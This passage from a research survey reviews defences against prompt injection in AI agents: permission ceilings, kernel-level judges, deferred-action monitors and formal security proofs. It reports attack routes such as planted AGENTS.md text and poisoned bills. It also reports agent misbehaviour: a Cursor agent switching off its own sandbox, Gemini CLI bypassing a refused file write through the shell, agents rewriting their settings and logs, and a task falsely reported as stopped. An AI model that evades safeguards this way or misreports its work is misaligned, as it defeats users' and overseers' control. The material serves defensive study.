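The list of forbidden actions made almost no difference because the attacks used none of them. The policy written for the task, which resembles Conseca's, still allowed 33 attacks. Giving each helper separate permissions reduced the number to 3, but the test covered only five small projects and one model, so it is weak evidence of how large the improvement would be elsewhere.

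CapScope more than doubled the average time. The model attempted the planted action in 34 of the CapScope runs, and in 27 of those it tried again after a refusal. In two of the seven failed repairs, the ceiling did not include permission to edit the code. In two others, the runner found the right edit but the orchestrator did not pass it to the patcher.

All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md, a file of instructions that the harness loads automatically. Planted text can influence which permissions the orchestrator requests for a helper, although it cannot raise the limit on those permissions. A similar problem could arise in the web shop if one helper read the log and another made the repair. The stranger's text could not make the first helper change the server, but that helper's report could still lead the second to do so.

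CapScope's checks run in the harness, before a command starts. Running the tests also runs the project's own code, which may take actions that CapScope cannot check, so Bouras and colleagues say a sandbox is still necessary.

### Judging each system call against the task

AgentBouncer checks what programs do after they start. In one of the attacks, a tool named validate_patch checks a proposed code change, as described, but also deletes a system file that holds group passwords. The tool call looks harmless, but the deletion requires a system call that the host can block.

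The check has five steps:

1. When a tool starts, AgentBouncer receives the tool call and the agent's explanation for it. It already has the user's task.
2. The kernel holds each file, process or network call and passes it to AgentBouncer, which runs outside the container where the tools run. Web requests go through a proxy that can read the full address and contents.
3. AgentBouncer looks for an earlier decision that covers the call, or a match in a list of 60 permissions that apply to every task, such as running standard system programs.
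4. If it finds neither, a model judges how necessary the access is for the task and how safe it is. The model should deny anything unsafe. The less necessary an access seems, the more certain the model must be that it is safe.
5. A denied call fails with an ordinary permission error, and the tool can continue with the rest of its work.

The model's answer about the same action can change with the user's request. Adding a line to a shell's start-up file makes sense if the user asked to add a folder to the program search path, but not if the user asked for a change to the project's README. Consulting a model about every system call would take about a day per task, but fewer than eight of the roughly 28,000 calls in an average task went to the model, because the list and earlier decisions covered the rest.

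Joos and Pradel assume that the user, the kernel and the agent's software are trustworthy, and that the attacker may control text, tools, scripts or project code. They combined 85 harmful goals with real programming tasks and delivered each goal by four routes. GPT-5.6 Luna was both the agent and the judge.

| How the attack arrived | Success without AgentBouncer | Success with AgentBouncer |
|---|---|---|
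| A command in the task description | 97.6% | 12.9% |
| A tool with a hidden function | 100% | 7.1% |
| A harmful script that the task description says to run | 100% | 15.3% |
| Harmful code that runs with the project's tests | 100% | 7.1% |

Overall, the attack success rate fell from 99.4% to 10.6%. The agent solved about as many ordinary tasks as before (73% compared with 71%), but the average task took 108 seconds instead of 60. With AgentSentinel, an earlier system that also watches events on the machine, 33.8% of the attacks succeeded. It checks an event after it has happened and then stops the program, and by then 24 attacks had already done their full damage.

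Most of the attacks that got past AgentBouncer used actions that did not look harmful in isolation, such as reading a configuration file. The judge's input also includes which file a program is about to write to, but not the content. Five of 20 attempts to put harmful code in a shell's start-up file succeeded for that reason.

Planted text can influence the judge. AgentBouncer does not show it tool results, but the task description and the agent's explanation may repeat what an attacker wrote. Attacks that placed text in the task description succeeded twice as often as the others. In the web shop, the judge would not read the stranger's log entry, but it might read the agent's explanation that the log shows a corrupt payment module, which would make removing the module look necessary. None of the tests of the four routes used a false diagnosis of this kind.

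### Holding an action until more evidence arrives

A monitor that must decide immediately may not yet have the evidence it needs. Suppose a setup guide tells a coding agent to install a hook that runs whenever someone commits code. Many projects need such hooks, but this one also tries to send a private key to a stranger, which becomes apparent only when the hook runs.

Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, let the monitor postpone its decision. The agent runs in a small virtual machine, and its only routes out are a shared project folder, a network proxy and the user's terminal. The monitor runs on the host and controls the folder and the network:

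1. For each file change or network request, the monitor applies the administrator's policy, which can lead it to release, refuse or defer the action.
2. If it defers a file change, it applies the change to a copy that only the agent sees. If it defers a request that would change something elsewhere, it holds the request and gives the agent a stand-in reply. A request to fetch a page needs an immediate decision, because the agent has to have the page.
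3. The agent continues working with the provisional changes.
4. A separate model or a person later reviews the deferred actions, together with the user's task, what the agent has done since and the outside text involved. The monitor then makes the changes permanent or discards them, and tells the agent about any refusal.

In the hook example, the policy blocks the attempt to send the key, and the reviewer can treat that attempt as a reason to discard the hook.

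Let T be the values that the agent has received from trusted sources, which may include the user's request. Let G(e) be the values that steer action e, such as a recipient or an address. The policy decides as follows:

- refuse e if a rule forbids it
- release e if every value in G(e) matches one in T, and the destination may receive the data that e carries
- defer e in all other cases

A payment goes through if the account number appears in the user's request, but waits for review if the number came from an email. When the host compares values, it ignores differences in capitalisation and spacing, but it does not recognise a value that the agent has changed in any other way.

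The attacker in this threat model controls outside text and knows how the monitor works. Even if the agent is completely hostile, nothing leaves the virtual machine until the monitor releases it, provided the virtual machine and the monitor are sound. The check on where values came from gives weaker protection because it relies on the agent not disguising them, and a hostile agent could encode a secret before sending it.

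The researchers compared several defences on AgentDojo's 629 attacks, with GPT-4.1 as the agent and as Kairos's reviewer:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks finished |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Repeating the user's request | 44.6% | 87.6% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% |

When Kairos refused every action it would normally have deferred, the attack success rate hardly changed, but the agent finished only 42.7% of ordinary tasks. So the policy stopped most of the attacks, and the later review made the system usable.

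Kairos performed worse on AgentDyn, where the agent has to discover the next steps as it works. It cut the attack success rate from 37.8% to 1.7%, and the agent completed almost as many tasks as before when there was no attack. But when an attack was present, the agent finished the user's task in only 37.1% of cases, compared with 55.5% without Kairos, because later steps depended on actions that the monitor was still holding. In a separate test, the team also found that attackers succeeded more often when they adapted their texts to the defence.

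These results measure the decision rules but not the virtual machine, because the benchmarks simulate their tools and an adapter passed the tool calls to the monitor. At a real boundary, the monitor would receive file changes and web requests without the names of the tools behind them, which would make them harder to judge. The benchmarks also contain no attack that builds up from legitimate steps, as the hook does, so they don't measure how often waiting exposes an attack that an immediate decision would have missed.

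In separate speed tests, the boundary added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 to each web request, not counting the reviewing model's time. The reviews increased token use by 18% in ordinary runs and 34% under attack.

### What a model still decides

All four teams used a model's judgement in their main tests, but at different points. Kairos can also use a person or a rule-based program instead of a model.

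| Design | Where the check runs | What a model decides | Outside text that can reach that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conseca | In the agent's control loop | The rules, before work begins | Only names that the developer trusts |
| CapScope | In the harness | The ceiling, before work begins, and each helper's share of it | File names for the ceiling; any project text for the shares |
| AgentBouncer | In the kernel and a separate program | Access that no stored permission or earlier decision covers | Anything repeated in the task description or the agent's explanation |
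| Kairos | On the host, outside the virtual machine | Actions that the policy defers, unless a person or another program decides | The text behind the action, marked as data |

The attack rates in the four studies come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the designs. The table does show that the timing of a model's decision affects what information it has. A model is hard to mislead if it decides before the work begins, but it then has to predict what the repair will involve. Waiting lets it judge an actual command, though an attacker may have written part of the evidence.

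Kairos limits the harm from a misled reviewer, because the reviewer can approve a deferred action but cannot override a rule that forbids an action. The administrator can therefore forbid any transfer of the customer table and leave less certain cases to review. The policy would probably defer the database downgrade, because the version number came from the log. The reviewer would then read the stranger's false diagnosis alongside a request to repair the shop, and could approve the downgrade as easily as the owner could.

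### Comparison with an agent that ignores planted instructions

Test results depend on which attacks the researchers thought of. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proposes a standard that an agent can be proved to meet or fail. It compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent whose model reads outside text as data and never obeys it. The two agents are otherwise identical. Both follow the same plan, which a trusted planner makes from the user's request before reading any outside text, and both run under the same monitor.

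The agent is relatively secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that they could not learn from the reference agent. Suppose Alice lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An email containing "send your calendar" may succeed, but this does not count as a leak because the attacker could have got the calendar by requesting a meeting. If an email gets the agent to send a password reset code, that is a leak, because no email would make the reference agent send one.

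Dongol proves that a "fence" makes any plan relatively secure. With a fence, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that a planted instruction could call, at or before the agent's first reading of outside text. The proof assumes that each planted instruction causes a single tool call, and that a schedule fixed in advance determines when the model obeys. The timing of the fence matters because an agent that reads an email and a secret while it still has its sending tool can leak the secret.

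A monitor that blocks everything also passes, because the reference agent runs under the same monitor and can do no more than the real one. Developers therefore have to measure task completion separately.

This standard covers only leaks, whereas many request substitutions change something without revealing anything. Dongol (2026), in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, extends the comparison to actions. For a run τ of the agent, let T(τ) be its trusted inputs, and let TE(τ) be the list of its trusted inputs and actions in the order they occur. Take any two runs with

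T(τ₁) = T(τ₂) and TE(τ₁) ≠ TE(τ₂)

The user's side was the same in both, so something else, normally the outside text, changed what the agent did. The agent has relative integrity if, for every such pair, the reference agent can produce both lists from matching starting points. The reference agent may read different outside text to do so.

### Paying a bill

One of Dongol's examples is a banking task from AgentDojo. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay an £80 electricity bill. The plan contains one payment, so an honest run gives

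TE = [task, pay(electricity company, £80)]

The attacker adds a line to the bill telling the agent to pay them £1,000 as well. The agent now makes two payments:

TE = [task, pay(attacker, £1,000), pay(electricity company, £80)]

No bill can make the reference agent pay twice, so the real agent lacks relative integrity. It still passes the test for leaks because the attacker learns nothing new.

A monitor could restrict payments to a list of the user's known billers. Or it could put up a fence by withdrawing the payment tool before the agent reads the bill. The two defences have different effects:

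| What the bill contains | List of known billers | Fence |
|---|---|---|
| Only the £80 charge | Allows the payment | Blocks the payment |
| An added instruction to pay a stranger £1,000 | Blocks the stranger's payment and allows the £80 | Blocks both payments |
| An added instruction to pay the electricity company another £80 | Allows both payments | Blocks both payments |

Dongol proves that the list restores relative integrity against instructions to pay someone who is not on it. The list does not stop a second payment to a listed biller, because each payment looks legitimate when the monitor checks it alone. The fence stops every unwanted payment but also prevents the agent from paying the bill.

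A limit of one payment would not fully solve the problem either, because the agent might use that payment on the planted instruction before it reaches the real bill. Dongol shows this with a small agent that can send only one message. The agent sends the message in the planted instruction first and can then no longer send the intended reply.

Relative integrity also allows some payments that the user would consider theft. If the attacker changes the payee on the bill to themselves, the reference agent pays them too, since the plan is to pay whoever the bill names. Dongol treats this as a weakness in the plan rather than a successful injection. The same applies to false data in the web shop. If the plan is to make whatever repair the log supports, the reference agent also downgrades the database. The standard can therefore detect planted instructions that add to the plan, but not false data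 that the plan relies on.

An agent can pass both the leak test and the action test and still be unsafe. In another example, a support agent asks a model whether a customer's email contains the right credential, and sends the order details if the model answers yes. An email containing "you have verified me" makes the model answer yes, and the same email works for every customer. The agent passes both tests because the reference agent also sends those details to honest customers, and the reference agent's replies already reveal whether a credential is correct. It fails a stricter standard, relative robustness, which requires the same runs of the reference agent to reproduce both the leak and the actions, because no single email gets two customers' details from the reference agent. Having the model only extract the credential from the email, and ordinary code compare it with the right one,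 fixes the problem.

Dongol checked the proofs with Isabelle/HOL, software that verifies each step of a mathematical argument. The proofs apply to simplified models of agents, so they cover a real product only if it matches the models' assumptions. The method also requires a plan made before the agent reads outside text. The web shop's agent chooses each command after seeing the result of the last, so it has no such plan, and there is no reference agent to compare it with. The owner could supply a plan by writing a fixed repair procedure, but the agent could then repair only the faults that the procedure covers.

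## Where do host-side controls fall short, and what do they cost?

The web shop's policy protects the server only if its controls are switched on and cover every route to what they protect. Even then, an attacker can do harm through actions the policy permits.

### Controls that are missing or switched off

Many people install an agent and keep its default settings. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) tests how much protection the recommended settings give in four open-source assistants. One is OpenClaw, the program that the tampered release of Cline installed. IronClaw is a new implementation of the same idea with security as its main goal, and Nanobot is designed to have as little code as possible. NemoClaw, from NVIDIA, runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox.

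The researchers wrote 16 attack scenarios in five categories. The attacker either sends the assistant messages through a chat service or supplies a malicious skill. They reset the assistant's virtual machine before each test, and a monitor in the kernel recorded whether the attack reached its goal. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three tries. The table leaves out scenarios that don't apply to a particular program.

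| What should stop the attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on how tools use the machine | 2 of 2 succeeded | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation between users, skills and sessions | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| A sandbox around program files, settings and passwords | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Limits on messages and web requests | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
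| Protection of logs and audits | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

OpenClaw does not use a sandbox by default, and all five attacks on files, settings and passwords succeeded. Nanobot's sandbox is also off by default because it works only on Linux. The researchers turned it on, as the documentation recommends, and it stopped all five attacks.

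NemoClaw shows the effect of a sandbox more directly because it runs OpenClaw itself inside one. The sandbox cut the successful attacks in that category from five to one. But all five attacks between users, skills and sessions still worked, because a sandbox around the whole assistant does not separate the people and skills that share it. All four assistants let one user extract another's conversations. To prevent this, an assistant would have to keep each user's session data and workspace separate.

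These results show what the software would stop if an attacker controlled the model, but not how often an attacker would gain control. Most tests used the open model Qwen3.5-122B. When the researchers repeated the IronClaw tests with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5, most attacks still worked, some after rewording. An expert could choose stricter settings, but Pirch and colleagues argue an ordinary user should not need to.

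Software sometimes ignores a limit that an administrator has set. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes tests by Elad Meged of Novee Security. He attacked Gemini CLI in the configuration that Google recommends for untrusted input, and the program failed to enforce one of the configured restrictions when it ran a command. Google's advisory covering the finding has the maximum severity score, 10.0. An administrator can catch this kind of fault by trying a forbidden action on the real installation instead of only reading its settings.

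An agent may also switch off a control. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) reports a test by the company Forever Security in which Cursor's sandbox blocked a harmful command. The agent then turned the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the attacker's page told it to. Cursor fixed the flaw on 1 October 2026. A sandbox the agent can turn off does not meet Anderson's condition that a program must be unable to alter the mechanism that checks it. Only the administrator should be able to turn the sandbox off.

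### Controls that miss a route

Li and colleagues looked for unchecked routes in three command-line agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. All three agents used the same model, and each of the thirteen experiments started in a fresh container without internet access. In some runs, a script issued tool calls in place of the model, to show what the harness would block regardless of the model's choices. In others, the model chose its own actions, normally in five runs per test. The researchers also varied the permission mode. "Bypass" mode lets an agent act without the usual approvals or sandbox.

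| What they tested | What they found | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Writing outside the project folder | In bypass mode, only Gemini CLI's file tool refused, and a shell command got around it | Apply the file rule to every process |
| Contacting an internal server | The web tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked the address; shell commands avoided the check in all three agents | Apply the network rule to every process |
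| Changing the agent's own settings | All three could do so in bypass mode, and Gemini CLI also in a stricter mode | Make the settings read-only |
| A model that approves actions | It blocked the action whenever its own reply failed, but it read text that the agent had written | Add a check that doesn't depend on a model |
| Notes for later sessions | The agents' notes became instructions in later sessions, and copies survived deletion | Review notes and record their origin |
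| Resuming a session | The permission mode did not carry over, but a scheduled task in Claude Code did | Ask again before restoring scheduled tasks |
| Files that change during the work | Only Claude Code's own writing tool checked for changes | Compare versions before writing |
| False dates | The agents ignored a false date in a file but accepted a false time from a tool | Have the harness supply the time |
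| The record of the session | Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite theirs in bypass mode; all three accepted a forged entry as the user's words | Keep the record where the agent can't write |
| Pages the agent has fetched | Their contents stayed in the session record after the task | Delete them when the task ends |
| Opening untrusted files | Claude Code used a restricted helper process; the researchers saw none in Gemini CLI, and Codex CLI has no such tool | Open them in a separate process |
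| Stopping tasks and using helpers | Claude Code reported a task as stopped while its process kept running; helpers had all their parent's permissions | Confirm that the process has ended; give helpers fewer permissions |
| Memory and secrets | None of the agents offered a memory limit, and one process could read another's keys | Set limits on the host and keep keys out of reach |

In the file-writing experiment, which needed no attacker, the researchers asked for a file outside the project folder. Gemini CLI's agent wrote it through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after its file tool had refused. An agent can therefore get around an incomplete check just by trying to finish its task. Outside bypass mode, Codex CLI's kernel sandbox and Claude Code's approval prompt stopped such writes.

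A harmless test run may be weak evidence that a control works. In the experiment on internal servers, Codex CLI's agent reached the server in all five runs and Gemini CLI's in one, while Claude Code's never tried, although the route was open there too. All three used the same model, so Li and colleagues think the difference probably came from the agents' standing instructions and tools.

The experiments did not measure how often attacks succeed, and the forged session entry works only if the attacker can already write to the user's files. The results apply to particular product versions. Five runs are too few to establish a rate, because even five out of five is compatible with a true rate of 57%.

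In July 2026, Pillar Security disclosed sandbox flaws in Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. According to Punto Informatico's *Fuga dalla sandbox*, most of the flaws arose because trusted software outside the sandbox acted on something the agent had written.

An attacker who knows how a defence works can deliberately search for routes it doesn't check. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that most published results for defences outside the model come from fixed sets of attacks. They list CaMeL, FIDES, Progent and three others, but tested only Progent. Its developers had reported that it cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%.

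Code in Progent checks every tool call, but a model writes the rules and can widen them as the agent works. The researchers therefore wrote an attack aimed at that model, presenting the harmful action as a necessary step that somebody had already approved. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, acted as the agent and also wrote the rules. The researchers combined eight tasks from each of three areas of AgentDojo with all the planted attacks for that area, and ran the study three times.

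| Area | Attacks that succeeded without a defence | With Progent | With Progent, adapted attack | Tasks finished under attack without a defence | With Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Email and calendar | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

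The adapted attack did worse on average than the ordinary one. Narisetty and colleagues think its softer wording made the agent less likely to obey, so the low figure may be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence. They tried one handwritten attack, on one weak model, and did not test attacks that use only permitted actions. They work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools on the same principle, and no independent reviewers have checked the study. The defence still did better than the twelve that Nasr and colleagues broke. But Hempel and colleagues found that adapting the attack made it more effective against Kairos.

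### Harmful actions that the policy permits

Suppose the owner of the web shop changed the server's configuration to close a security hole but has not yet marked the new version as good. To reopen the hole, the stranger sends broken orders with text that blames the new configuration for the failures, and the agent asks the manager to restore the last good version.

The manager checks the agent's token, which is valid. The operation is on the permitted list and has no argument that the stranger could have chosen. The agent has not tried to open a forbidden file or contact an outside address. If a model also compares the action with the owner's request, it will probably find that restoring a configuration is a normal way to repair a server. Because every check passes, the manager restores the configuration, which reopens the hole.

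A stricter check of the same kind would not solve this. Suppose a check bases its verdict on the request, the action and the available evidence. If the stranger makes the evidence look exactly as it would after a real configuration fault, the check has the same inputs during the attack as it would after a real fault, so it gives the same verdict. It must either permit the harmful repair or block a necessary one.

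A better verdict requires evidence the stranger couldn't have written. For example, before restoring anything, the manager could place its own test order and find that checkout works. But someone has to write a separate test for each kind of fault.

Permitted steps can also combine to cause harm, as Meged found in the coding agents he tested. One part of the harness approved a command because it looked safe, and another published the command's output because that was the default. Neither decision was wrong alone, he told Help Net Security, but together they exposed secrets. Anthropic repeatedly fixed the flaws he reported, and he used each fix to work out where to look next. Checking commands one at a time cannot prevent these combinations, so the host also has to control where each step's output can go.

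Because some harmful repairs will pass, the owner needs ways to limit and undo the damage. The simplest is for the manager to save the current configuration before replacing it, so that the owner can restore it. Agents rarely have a more general way to undo changes. Li and colleagues compared agents with operating systems and found that 19 of the 65 missing mechanisms concern files, simultaneous work and stored state. They call for a log that records each step before it happens and reverses it where possible. A log can't take back an email or recover data stolen while the system was vulnerable, so the manager should hold actions that can't be undone until the owner approves them.

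Backups help with damage that the owner discovers late. They have to be out of reach of both the agent and the manager and go back far enough to include a version from before the attack.

Rate limits, such as the policy's limit on restarts, would not help here, because the attack needs only one restore. Limits do matter for the owner's bill, because an attacker who keeps an agent busy makes its owner pay for the tokens the agent uses, and Li and colleagues found no cap on those tokens.

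The owner can also review what the agent did, using a record that the agent cannot alter and that preferably links each action to the text that led to it. The owner might then notice the next morning that the reason for restoring the configuration came from a delivery note. However, the vulnerability remains until somebody reads the record.

### The cost in blocked tasks, time and attention

In the test by Narisetty and colleagues, Progent cut the share of tasks finished under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%. The completion rate didn't change for banking tasks, but it fell by roughly half for email and calendar tasks, where no attack had succeeded even without Progent. The drop might be smaller with a stronger model.

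Developers can report a smaller loss of finished tasks than other researchers find. CaMeL's developers report that the agent finished 77% of AgentDojo tasks with their defence and 84% without it. In tests by Choi and colleagues and by Hempel and colleagues, CaMeL more than halved the number of finished tasks. The models and test conditions differed, so an administrator would have to measure the loss on their own tasks.

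Checks by a model also use time and tokens. Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task because the model wrote and updated rules throughout the work. Li and colleagues measured 30,000 to 180,000 input tokens per action judged by Claude Code's monitor, and about 6,000 for Codex CLI's, so a repair with twenty judged commands would add 600,000 to 3.6 million tokens in Claude Code and about 120,000 in Codex CLI. When the monitor's replies failed, the agents waited one to three minutes before blocking the action. CapScope and AgentBouncer increased the average time per task by 80% to 120%.

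The work of writing and maintaining a policy is harder to quantify, and none of these studies measured it in hours. Every change to the shop can require a new rule or make an old one wrong. Some mistakes cause a visible failure, such as a repair that the manager refuses, but others remain hidden. In FIDES, for example, data that a developer forgot to label counts as trusted, so the omission weakens the defence without blocking anything.

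An administrator can avoid some of this work by asking the user to approve exceptions, but each prompt takes the user's attention. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved 93% of requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the rate alone doesn't show that users were careless.

Software makers still rely on such prompts. Forever Security reported ways for a malicious project to read files elsewhere on a developer's computer. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft and Anthropic declined the reports because their products first ask the developer whether to trust a project. Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research, replied that an agent is unusable in a project without that trust, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'". That is his opinion rather than a measurement, but users who must accept a prompt before they can work have little reason to consider their answer, and one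 click then covers everything in the project.

### Whether a model should make the deciding check

Fixed rules block useful work partly because nobody can list in advance everything a repair will need. In the March 2026 position paper *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, most of whom work at NVIDIA, argue that agents must be able to change their plans and permissions as they work, and that a model has to judge some of those changes.

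In one example, a developer asks an agent to find out why a service crashes. The initial policy lets the agent read the source code and run tests. But the crash happens only on the live system, so the agent needs a log stored elsewhere, and that log determines which files it needs next. In another example, a billing service has moved to a new address. Ordinary code can detect the change, but it can't easily tell whether the new address is relevant to the task or adds a risky source of data.

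Static rules can be too loose as well as too strict. If a user asks an agent to pay Joe back for flowers, a rule may ensure the money goes to Joe. But if the agent looks up the price online, planted text can still raise the amount.

Xiang and colleagues accept that an attacker can deceive a judging model, so they would restrict what it reads and decides. The model would receive a short, structured description of the proposed change, without the web page or log behind it, and could only approve or reject it. A model could also write a small program to check one step, such as one that accepts a revenue figure only from a particular table cell. They prefer ordinary rules wherever those are enough, and would ask a person when the user's intention is unclear. They aim to make attacks harder, since they don't think a general-purpose agent can offer a complete guarantee.

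They also argue that existing tests overstate how well fixed plans work. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or policy along the way.

Other researchers want the check that decides on an action to use no model. Li and colleagues object that even a separate monitor has to read the agent-written action it judges. Codex CLI's reviewing model also received tool results and the agent's reasons, and the harness stored the model's verdict in a file that the agent could change. A persuasive explanation does not make ordinary code more lenient when it checks an action against a written rule. Narisetty and colleagues also favour having a small, predictable program make the decision.

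In Progent, code makes each decision, but a model can still influence those decisions by widening the permissions. Xiang and colleagues criticise this design because an attacker's text can reach that model. The two sides therefore agree that a model shouldn't read an attacker's text and then grant permissions based on it. They disagree about whether a model should be allowed to grant permissions even if its input is restricted.

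No experiment has settled this. Xiang and colleagues present no tests of their proposal, and Li and colleagues showed what the monitors read but did not try to trick one into approving a harmful action.

In the web shop, the choice matters when the agent needs a log that the policy does not cover. A restricted model could approve the request at night, but without one, the system would have to wait for the owner unless it already had a suitable rule. The administrator could also let the model approve access to other logs but protect the customer table with a fixed rule, so that a mistaken approval would at worst expose a log.

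Neither a structured description nor a fixed rule would reliably stop the harmful configuration restore. The description would omit the stranger's wording, but it could still include the statement that orders began to fail after the configuration changed. A fixed rule that permits the restore would apply regardless of the reason.
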